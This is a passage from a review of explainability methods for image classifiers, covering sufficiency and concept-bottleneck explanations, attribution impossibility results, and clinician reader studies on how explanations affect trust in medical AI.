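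Other networks can't skip a patch, so the removed pixels must be replaced. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) estimates the missing pixels and adds noise, and *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) substitutes a heavily blurred copy of the image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs its tests with two kinds of replacement because the scores depend on the choice. A blurred patch looks more natural than a black one, but blurring erases fine texture and leaves large shapes partly visible, so a test that uses blurring will tend to understate the importance of large, familiar signs.

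### How much of the image a prediction needs

Most explanations have a fixed size, such as five regions, chosen because it is easy to read. In *MOXIE* (October 2026), Chowdhury and Dubey introduce a method that varies the size and measures what each size preserves. They divided each image into about 100 segments and compared the method with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs for partly hidden copies of an image. They kept LIME's five highest-weighted segments, blacked out the rest and ran the classifier again. For one skin image, the classifier's confidence in basal cell carcinoma fell from 0.99 to almost zero. For one blood cell, its confidence fell from 1.00 to zero, and it fell by more than 0.9 in 76% to 80% of the blood-cell images.

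MOXIE searches for sets of segments that do well on two goals at once, keeping the confidence close to the original and keeping few segments. It starts with random sets, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for 50 rounds. At the end it keeps every set that no other set beats on both goals. Plotted together, these sets form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Three points on the curve for the skin image were:

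| Segments kept | Confidence in basal cell carcinoma |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 |
| 22% | 0.20 |
| 36% | 0.69 |

The smallest set mainly covers the centre of the lesion, where a dermatologist would look. The larger sets include surrounding skin and the border of the image. A reader who saw only the smallest set would find it reasonable and would not know that it preserves almost none of the classifier's confidence.

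The black background weakens these results. The classifier called 38 of the 50 skin images ordinary moles, and for those its confidence stayed nearly full when only about 1% of the image was visible, most likely because it calls almost any black image a mole. If so, blacking out most of a carcinoma pushes the answer towards "mole", and part of the drop from 0.99 comes from the black pixels. The test also puts LIME at a disadvantage, because LIME estimates what each segment contributes when many others are visible and doesn't guarantee that five will be enough by themselves.

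Chowdhury and Dubey report that MOXIE beat LIME on every image, but they scored MOXIE's whole curve against LIME's single point. A fairer measure is how often MOXIE found a set at least as good as LIME's on both goals and better on one. It did so for 94% to 97% of LIME's explanations of skin images, but only 27% to 39% of those for blood cells. Chowdhury and Dubey haven't yet tested the alternatives with experts.

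### Choosing how much output to preserve

Two methods from 2025 let the user set the requirement in advance. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define several kinds of pixel set:

- A sufficient set gives the original class when everything else is masked, and no smaller part of it does.
- A necessary set changes the class when it is masked.
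- A complete set does both.
- A δ-complete set is a complete set that also keeps at least a share δ of the original confidence, where the user chooses δ.
- A 1-complete set matches the original confidence.

Finding the smallest sets exactly would take too long, so the software approximates them. It ranks the pixels by their influence on the answer, then adds them one at a time to a blank image while removing them from the original, until both images meet the conditions.

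Across three networks and three collections of everyday photographs, about 4% of the image was enough to preserve the class, but matching the confidence required about 53%. For one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier's confidence was 0.6 on the full image and 0.04 on the sufficient set. With a thousand categories, 0.04 can still be the highest score, but in a yes-or-no cancer classifier, a scan that scored 0.04 would normally count as negative. AUC also depends on how the classifier ranks patients by confidence, so an explanation that preserves only the class may not preserve the performance that people are trying to explain.

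Kelly and Chockler also found that showing a network more of an image doesn't always help. A small set of pixels was enough for one network to recognise a ladybird, but adding a few more from the same photograph changed its answer to "newt". When given the whole photograph, the network answered "ladybird" again.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) presents conformal explainers, which control how often an explanation preserves the classifier's original class. A conformal explainer starts with an existing heatmap method and a set of calibration images. For each calibration image, it finds the highest importance threshold at which the pixels above it still give the original class. It then picks a single threshold low enough for, say, 95% of these images and applies it to new ones. If the new images come from the same source, the explanations should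 preserve the class about 95% of the time.

Explanations that lose less can be much larger. At the 95% setting, the most efficient heatmap method in the study, using whole segments instead of single pixels, kept an average of 24% of the image for ten kinds of animal. For 102 kinds of flower it kept 95%, so it simplified very little. Distinguishing many similar flowers may take more detail, though the flower classifier also had only 1,020 training images.

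The method sometimes fell short of its target. It preserved the class 90.5% of the time on photographs of pets, and one version that worked with single pixels did so only 78.7% of the time on dogs and cats. A likely reason, which the ladybird illustrates, is that the method treats a larger region as at least as good as a smaller one.

The 95% is also an average over images, so all the cases that only the classifier gets right could be among the 5% that fail. Developers could calibrate on those cases separately, but the 15 cancers in the screening example would be too few to guarantee 95%. Even the most conservative threshold based on 15 cases can guarantee only 15/16, or about 94%.

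### Familiar data and new data

A simplified explanation that matches a classifier's predictions at one hospital may not match them at the next. Friedman and colleagues showed this kind of failure in small language models, using tasks that let them control exactly what was new. They trained networks to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the part that determines which earlier bracket the network uses. Compressing that part to four dimensions left nearly 100% of the predictions unchanged on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original networks were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often gave different answers.

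They found a smaller effect in networks trained on Java to predict the next character of computer code. They counted only predictions that the original network got right. Simplifying one component left 75% of the network's predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it had not been trained on. The gap did not appear in Java code that was nested more deeply than the training examples.

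A simplified model may lose performance on unfamiliar data because simplification keeps whatever varies most in familiar data. A feature that is rare or weak in familiar data contributes little to that variation, so simplification drops it even if the network depends on it elsewhere. Ten-feature summaries of medical image networks may lose performance in the same way. However, another simplified model did slightly better than the original network on deeply nested brackets, so anyone who trusted it would have overestimated the network.

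The gaps may differ in size for image classifiers, but the practical advice easily applies to them too. Developers can fit a surrogate or choose features at one hospital, then measure agreement at another, especially on the cases where only the classifier is right.

### Several explanations for one prediction

MOXIE's larger sets for the skin image both add segments to the smaller ones and drop some, so they are different combinations that support the same answer to different degrees. We should expect this when evidence is repeated. In the earlier example of nine squares, where any one square with the signal is enough, 511 combinations of squares preserve the output in full.

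Each of those 511 explanations is correct if it claims only that its squares are enough, but developers can still choose among them based on plausibility. If one combination contains only familiar signs, developers can present that one, and it will pass the sufficiency test and satisfy the experts without mentioning unfamiliar evidence that would have been enough by itself. The explanation "Any one of these nine squares is enough" is short and avoids this problem.

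Explanations can also differ between networks that do the same task. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained six kinds of network to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, and retrained each kind ten times. Heatmaps from the same kind of network were usually similar, but heatmaps from different kinds generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well.

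Each heatmap might be faithful to its own network, but a scientist studying a disease can't treat one network's evidence as the only evidence in the images. Features confirmed for one retinal sex classifier may not apply to another. Poor explanations can also cause some of the disagreement, so Re Depaolini and Hasson measured how well LIME's formula fitted the network for every image.

### What a list of importance scores cannot prove

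There is also a mathematical limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each feature of an input, such as a pixel, an importance score $\phi_j$. Their result covers methods with two properties. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for a baseline:

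$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-E\big[f(X)\big]$$

A method is linear, in their sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The question is whether a user can tell from the scores how the output would change if one feature changed a little. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
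2. The model could belong to a rich family, which includes models with any behaviour of interest near the image and simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the scores has

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

which is no better than guessing. Sensitivity and specificity here refer to the worst case over all the models in the family.

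An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature's value is 2 and its baseline is 0. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the feature's value. Another model's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both models, because both outputs went from 0 to 1. But increasing the feature a little more raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score measures the total change from the baseline, so the user can't tell from it how the output would respond to a further increase.

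Under the theorem, SHAP may still succeed on a particular classifier, but its scores alone can't establish that it did. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, on handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They checked whether each method's scores could predict if brightening a single pixel would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients and LIME all did about as well as guessing. The effects of single pixels are hard to predict, and scores for larger regions might be more informative.

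This theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they give the right answer for a small enough change. But in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative when the model could be any smooth function. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. Both methods become informative only with further assumptions about the model.

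Researchers can get around the impossibility result by asking a precise question and running the classifier many times. For example, they can change a watermark and see whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues can calculate how many runs are enough. In one of their examples, detecting an effect of ten pixels with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach can't search for an unknown texture across a whole scan. Researchers first need a candidate feature that they can change as a unit.

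### When leaving things out is harmless

Complete explanations are still impractical. An explanation consisting of half an image, or of 302 contributions to a logit, is more than a radiologist can use in a working day. Someone who tries to read all of it may understand less than someone who reads five well-chosen items.

An omission is harmless if it could not change the decision. Suppose the cited evidence puts the logit at 2, the threshold is 0, and everything left out shifts the logit by at most 0.5 on scans like this one. The classifier would flag the scan anyway, so a clinician deciding whether to order a biopsy loses nothing by not hearing about the rest. But in the scan from the first section, the omitted texture measurements determined the classification. The two explanations could look equally short and sensible, so somebody has to measure the omitted part even if the clinician never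 sees it.

A short list of reasons can be a legitimate explanation, but only for a stated purpose. There is a precedent in American lending law, which requires lenders who refuse a loan to tell the applicant the "principal reasons", not the whole formula. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposal to choose those reasons by their average contribution to the decision. They concluded that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

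Some omissions may even be harmless to a scientist. For example, an explanation could leave out the fine detail that the mammogram networks used but did not need for soft tissue lesions.

A short explanation can also include measurements of how closely it matches the classifier. The rule in the screening example would be much less dangerous if radiologists knew that it matches the classifier on 98% of scans but on none of the 15 cancers that only the classifier found. They would then know not to dismiss an alarm just because the rule couldn't account for it.

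## Using a model that is its own explanation

The rule in the screening example failed because it was a second model that only imitated the first. Developers can avoid this by building a classifier whose own calculation is simple enough to read. The explanation then describes exactly what the classifier does, but the classifier may be less accurate than an opaque one. If it was meant to outperform experts, it could lose enough accuracy that it no longer does.

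### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Its central claim is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything a classifier computes, it would be the classifier, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation will be inaccurate for some inputs, and users can't tell which.

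A surrogate's agreement with a model doesn't prove much about how the model works either. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. People would then conclude that the model uses race when it doesn't.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. However, that project used measurements that were meaningful individually, while a single pixel means very little. For images, Rudin says only that some forms of interpretability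 need not reduce accuracy.

Everything in a partial explanation can be true, as it was in "Any one of these nine squares is enough," so "wrong" is too strong a word.

Rudin argues that if a hidden pattern is useful enough for an opaque model to use, a readable model might find it too. This depends on whether the readable model can express the pattern briefly. The invented scan in the first section has an explicit formula, but the formula has 302 terms, and Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can handle at once. The formula would be readable only if somebody could combine the 300 texture measurements into one meaningful quantity.

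### From image to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model uses a network to score an image on each concept in a fixed list, usually from 0 to 1. It then predicts the label from those scores alone, often with a weighted sum. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one such model that identified birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and another that graded arthritis in knee X-rays.

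Suppose a made-up model separates two similar birds, A and B, using three concepts:

$$z=-1+4\,c_{\text{rusty flank}}+2\,c_{\text{yellow legs}}-3\,c_{\text{wing bar}}$$

For one photograph the concept scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The logit is $-1+3.2+1-1.2=2$, so the model's score for species A is 0.88. If a birdwatcher can clearly see a wing bar and changes the third concept score to 1, the logit falls to 0.2 and the score for species A falls to 0.55, close to 0.5. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention, and heatmaps don't allow it.

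A model limited to experts' concepts could still outperform the experts by detecting those concepts more reliably or weighing them better. But it can't use evidence those concepts don't capture. If REDMOD could use only signs such as a widened duct or a visible mass, it would have little evidence in scans that look normal.

### What concept scores can hide

That limit holds only if each score measures only the concept it is named after. In practice, scores often carry other information about the label, which researchers call leakage. Suppose both birds have yellow legs, and "yellow legs" is the only concept on the list. A correct yes-or-no answer can't separate the species. But if developers train both parts of the model together, the first can learn to give species A a score of 0.9 and species B a score of 0.8, and the second can learn the formula $z=40c-34$. The logits are then 2 and −2,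 so the model tells the species apart even though its explanation for both is "yellow legs".

Leakage can account for a lot of accuracy. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied the standard test collection for these models, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained simple classifiers to identify the species from only the concept labels that people had assigned to each photograph. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The labels contain errors, and a network can detect shades that a yes-or-no label doesn't record, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. Still, the named concepts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

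Researchers have several ways to detect leakage, but most miss some of it. The simplest is to round every score to 0 or 1 and predict the label again. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on labels for individual photographs, accuracy fell from 57% to 52%. Accuracy hardly changed (69% to 68%) with the more common kind of training, which gives every photograph of a species the same list of concepts. A network trained that way can recognise the species by any means and then output that species' list, so even the rounded scores identify the bird.

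Another approach compares predicted concepts with true ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $\hat C$ is the predicted concept, $C$ the true one and $Y$ the label, leakage about the label means that

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes a similar comparison by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the classifier trained on the predicted concepts does better, those concepts are leaking.

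A model can pass these tests by ignoring its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. To catch this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the scores a user would see. For a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with many numbers but displays only one score, accuracy dropped from 68% to 52%. They also blurred the part of the bird each concept refers to. The displayed scores fell by an average of 0.034, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

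Leakage is especially awkward in a superhuman classifier because evidence unfamiliar to experts can end up in the score for a familiar concept. Suppose a pancreatic cancer model outputs "widened duct: 0.9" based on texture. A radiologist who sees a normal duct would correct the score to 0 and unknowingly delete the texture evidence.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that banning leakage is impractical because concept lists are almost never complete. In one experiment with only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a version with 500 additional unnamed values. Training penalised the larger model for errors that remained after it received the true concepts, and it still responded well to interventions.

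Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two copies of the non-leaky model trained from different random starts. Espinosa Zarlenga offers this as evidence that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way. That seems fair, but it also means that a list of the top five concepts would be nearly identical for two models whose accuracy differs by 26 percentage points, and would leave out whatever accounts for the difference.

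Keeping the extra values separate from the named concepts at least makes it possible to measure how much they add. A report could list the contributions to the logit as 1.2 from named concepts and 2.5 from unnamed evidence, and a radiologist would then know that the alarm could be correct even if the named concepts were wrong.

### Taking the concepts from a trained classifier

Developers can get the list of concepts from an opaque classifier instead of from experts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the classifier. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, names each feature by comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't. It then labels whether each concept is present in up to about 1,000 images. A new layer learns to predict those labels, and a weighted sum with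 few nonzero weights turns its outputs into a class.

The method limits how many concepts a decision uses. A concept's contribution is its output multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. The researchers count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total, and adjust the model until that count is an average of five per decision. Individual decisions can therefore use more than five, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes the method as restricting each prediction to five concepts.

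| Model | Birds, accuracy | Skin lesions, accuracy | Skin lesions, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Extracted concepts, about 5 per decision | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| Extracted concepts, average for limits of 5 to 30 | 74.2% | 75.5% | 71.5% |
| Best earlier method, about 5 per decision | 69.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% |

This clearly improves on earlier concept bottlenecks, but the opaque classifier is still more accurate. The 6.6-point gap amounts to about 100 more mistakes on roughly 1,500 skin images.

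The limit of five concepts per decision helps control leakage. De Santis and colleagues tested replacing the bird concepts with random words. The real concepts gave higher accuracy at three to five per decision, but the random words did about as well at ten or more, where the concepts' names therefore explained very little of the accuracy.

The remaining 5% of the contributions can be enough to reverse the decision. In a yes-or-no version of the model, suppose the absolute values of the contributions add up to 20, but positive and negative ones mostly cancel and leave a logit of 0.5. The omitted concepts could then contribute as much as 1, and without them the logit would be −0.5.

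The short list of concepts is useful when the model makes a mistake. The model mistook one skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma, mainly because of a concept named "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the answer. But a person can read only the final sum, because an opaque network still turns the image into concepts. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't systematically check whether this network learned the concepts as intended. GPT-4.1 also has to recognise a concept to label it, which makes unfamiliar textures harder to label.

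*AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts one at a time, looking for each new one among the cases where the readable model and the opaque one disagree, and it uses more concepts on difficult images. It stays close to the opaque model's accuracy with fairly few concepts. This looks promising for superhuman classifiers, because the disagreements should include the cases that a short, fixed list of concepts fails to capture.

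### Comparing parts with training examples

Prototype networks don't need names at all. They explain a prediction by showing that part of the image resembles part of a training image. The network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors $z_n$, one for each location, and compares them with a set of learned prototype vectors $p_j$. In a simple version, the best match anywhere in the image gives the prototype's activation, and a weighted sum gives the logit for class $c$:

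$$a_j=\max_n \cos(z_n,p_j),\qquad \ell_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j$$

If a bird's crest matches a prototype with a similarity of 0.8 and the prototype's weight is 3, the crest adds 2.4 to the logit. The user sees the crest next to the training photograph it resembles.

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of 4 to 12 vectors because one vector describes a pair of horns poorly. The vectors in a set compete for locations; otherwise, the vectors for the left and right horn could both match whichever horn is clearer. A vector with no good match can be left unmatched, but it still counts in the set's average, so a missing part lowers the activation.

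The model correctly identified the gazelle's sex in 87.9% of 240 test photographs from cameras that had supplied no training images. An opaque classifier using the same underlying features reached 89.1%, a difference of about three photographs. Earlier models, both readable and opaque, had reached about 75%, so better features affected accuracy far more here than readability did, much as Rudin would predict.

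The most influential prototypes showed horns, necks and bodies. Three showed habitat, which can correlate with sex because of where the cameras are and how the animals behave. The researchers deleted those three and briefly retrained the model, which is usually easier than removing a shortcut from an opaque network. The model's performance hardly changed.

However, people can tell a gazelle's sex themselves, since males have much longer horns. When the evidence is unfamiliar, a prototype has the same weakness as a heatmap, since it can match two patches of pancreas without showing what they have in common. The location of a match can also mislead, because the feature vector at one position may include information from elsewhere in the image.

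### Adding up small patches

BagNets fix the location problem by design. A BagNet cuts the image into small overlapping patches, scores each one without access to the others, and averages the scores:

$$z=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is a patch and $s$ is the network that scores it. The output is the average of the patch scores, so a map of those scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the output.

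In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues trained a BagNet to predict sex from retinal photographs. It performed about as well as Inception-v3, a standard network that can relate distant parts of an image. Patches from the optic disc mostly supported "male", and patches around the fovea mostly supported "female".

This shows that a model can reach that level of accuracy without comparing distant parts of the retina, for example by measuring how far the disc is from the fovea. A BagNet can still add up the total area that vessels cover, so some of the vessel features that Delavari and colleagues confirmed could contribute. Inception-v3 may use different evidence, so the result doesn't show that it relies only on local details. Each patch score also comes from an opaque network, so the study narrowed down where the evidence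 is without identifying what it is.

Some tasks need a wider view. A BagNet couldn't compare the lengths of two hand bones unless both fitted in one patch. Saralajew and colleagues put BagNets inside concept bottleneck models for birds. The accuracy of species predictions made from the concept scores fell from 72% with a standard network to 43% with 33-pixel-wide patches and 16% with 9-pixel-wide patches. Part of the drop came from the small patches blocking leakage, but the concept predictions also got worse. Even with local patches, scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the bird's head, which is a good clue to its species.

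### A readable model of breast cancer risk

The closest thing to a test on a superhuman task involves Mirai, an opaque network that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms and outperforms standard clinical risk models. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (*AsymMirai*, 2024) suspected that Mirai relied on differences between the left and right breast, and built a simpler model around that idea. According to *Mammo-FM* (2025), this model maps how much the two breasts differ at each location, takes the largest difference in each of two standard views, and averages the two numbers.

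Donnelly and colleagues concluded that their readable model approximated Mirai's predictive power and that local asymmetry was a key to Mirai's reasoning. The first conclusion is encouraging for readable models, since a single idea recovered much of what an opaque network could do. Similar performance isn't enough to establish the second, because a model can imitate another's predictions using different features, as Rudin, a co-author of the study, pointed out in 2018. A direct test would change the asymmetry in a mammogram and measure Mirai's response.

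### When a readable model is good enough

To measure how much accuracy a readable model gives up, developers can train a readable and an opaque model on the same data. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how well readable ones perform. Developers then need to compare the loss in accuracy with the opaque model's lead over experts. If the opaque skin classifier in the table beat dermatologists by four points of balanced accuracy, the five-concept version would be about one point worse than the dermatologists.

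A list of concepts from experts suits a task where the classifier outperforms them by applying familiar signs more consistently. If it outperforms them by using signs nobody has described, developers need extracted concepts, prototypes or patches, some of which will have no reliable name.

The same loss of accuracy can be trivial in one setting and unacceptable in another. An ecologist who wants the sex ratio of a gazelle population can measure the model's error rate on a labelled sample and correct the estimate, so three extra mistakes in 240 photographs do little harm. A hospital can't correct for missed cancers this way. It would need to test the readable model on the cancers that the opaque model finds and radiologists miss. If the readable model misses them too, the hospital has a reason to keep the opaque one, and researchers can search those scans for evidence that the readable model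 doesn't use.

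## What experts do with the explanations they are shown

A hospital that keeps an opaque classifier will probably show its radiologists an explanation with each answer. Whether the explanation is faithful and whether it improves their decisions are separate questions.

Explanations have so far had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies of these effects. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Seeing the AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

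### How a reader study works

In a reader study, clinicians judge cases with known answers, and researchers compare their decisions with and without AI help. To learn what the explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer, and enough cases where the AI is wrong. The main outcomes are accuracy, confidence and reliance, which is how often people follow the advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

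Average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the AI is right in a share $p$ of yes-or-no cases, and people follow correct advice with probability $a$ and wrong advice with probability $w$. Their accuracy is

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-w)$$

With $p=0.7$, $a=0.8$ and $w=0.5$, they are right 71% of the time. If an explanation makes them 10 points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad, their accuracy rises to 75%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same change raises accuracy from 77% to 85%. People gain more from being persuaded when the classifier is better, so explanations of a superhuman classifier could raise accuracy in a reader study even if they had nothing to do with its computation. The gap between $a$ and $w$ is a better sign than accuracy of whether people can tell good advice from bad, and in this example it stays at 0.3.

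*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. Written explanations led participants to follow 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations improved reliance overall, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped anyone tell correct advice from wrong advice.

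### Heatmaps that reveal a biased model

In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps keep a bad model from misleading clinicians. Malcom and Smith describe the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They saw the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients who had acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were in each case.

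The full set had nine cases. Two came without AI, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. Three came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the 73.0% baseline without AI.

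| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Clinicians had a fair chance to notice the problem, because some maps highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so many probably had no reason to look for such a sign.

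Training clinicians to distrust maps that highlight odd regions might fix this, but if the classifier outperforms experts, an odd region could be the evidence they miss, and the training would teach clinicians to reject it.

### Marked regions and example images

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an online experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a supposed AI tool, which was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the important regions. The other saw what the researchers called global explanations, each of which was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's.

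When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, with no significant difference between the groups. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice (about 19 seconds versus 23) and agreed with it sooner, whether it was right or wrong. Yet the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they rated the advice or how confident they felt, so they seemed unaware of its influence.

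Radiologists had prepared the advice and drawn the boxes, so the experiment measured the effect of plausible explanations that didn't describe any model's actual computation. It also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the boxes helped participants or the comparison images hindered them.

In one of the eight cases, a rib fracture, only 46% of physicians shown a comparison image gave the right diagnosis after correct advice, against 64% of those shown a box. In the other seven cases, the figure was at least 80% for both groups. The fracture was probably hard to see, and a box helps because physicians can recognise a fracture once they look in the right place. A box would help less with the hand X-rays in the study by Yune and colleagues, where radiologists found the highlighted places but couldn't see what distinguished men from women.

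Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used a more careful way of choosing examples, called Bayesian Teaching. It treats an explanation as a lesson. The probability of choosing a set of examples $D$ to explain the classifier's answer $\Theta$ is

$$P_T(D\mid\Theta)\propto P_L(\Theta\mid D)\,P_T(D)$$

Here $P_L(\Theta\mid D)$ is the probability that a learner trained only on the examples $D$ would give the same answer as the classifier, and $P_T(D)$ is a preference for certain kinds of set. The classifier detected pneumothorax, and each set contained four X-rays: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. Software drew 10,000 random sets and picked one that would almost certainly lead the learner to the classifier's answer.

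The learner had only four numbers to set, which determined how suspicious pixels had to be, and how many were needed, for an image to count as a pneumothorax. The original network supplied the suspicion score of every pixel, so the learner could learn the classifier's threshold for a pneumothorax from the examples, but not what makes a pixel suspicious.

Seven radiology residents and a medical student studied the examples and heatmaps, then predicted the classifier's answer correctly on an average of six X-rays out of eight. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had just seen the heatmap of the same X-ray, and the classifier calculates its answer from the scores in that map. They then decided whether to certify the classifier for images like that X-ray, and did so in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong. Adding examples to the heatmap made no reliable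 difference.

Their decisions mostly depended on whether they agreed with the diagnosis. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, they gave agreement as a reason. Experts who judge this way would withhold approval from a classifier in the cases where it is right and they are wrong.

Examples gave no clear advantage in another study either. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* divided 121 participants into three groups, whose AI advice came with performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or examples. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in every group, so performance figures worked about as well as an explanation.

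### Fluent text

Current multimodal models give their explanations in sentences. Readers like this, but a sentence can be correct about the patient without describing how the model reached its answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that some models answer questions about X-rays without relying on the X-ray. Such a model might correctly describe a hazy lower lobe without basing the description on the image.

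Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared written explanations with heatmaps. Their participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with text and 20 with both. The advice was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which gave four kinds of case:

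| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

Averaged over all cases, people were about equally accurate in the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. When the advice was wrong but the text contained mostly correct information, people were 10.1% more likely to accept the advice than with no explanation. They still ranked text as their favourite format and heatmaps as their least favourite. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two gave equally accurate advice.

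The "confusing" cases, where the advice is right but its explanation looks wrong to a radiologist, are the closest to using a superhuman classifier. In these cases, people did better with text alone than with heatmaps (by 6.6 points) or with both (by 5.7 points). They seem to have examined the text less critically, which helped here because the advice was correct but hurt them when it was wrong.

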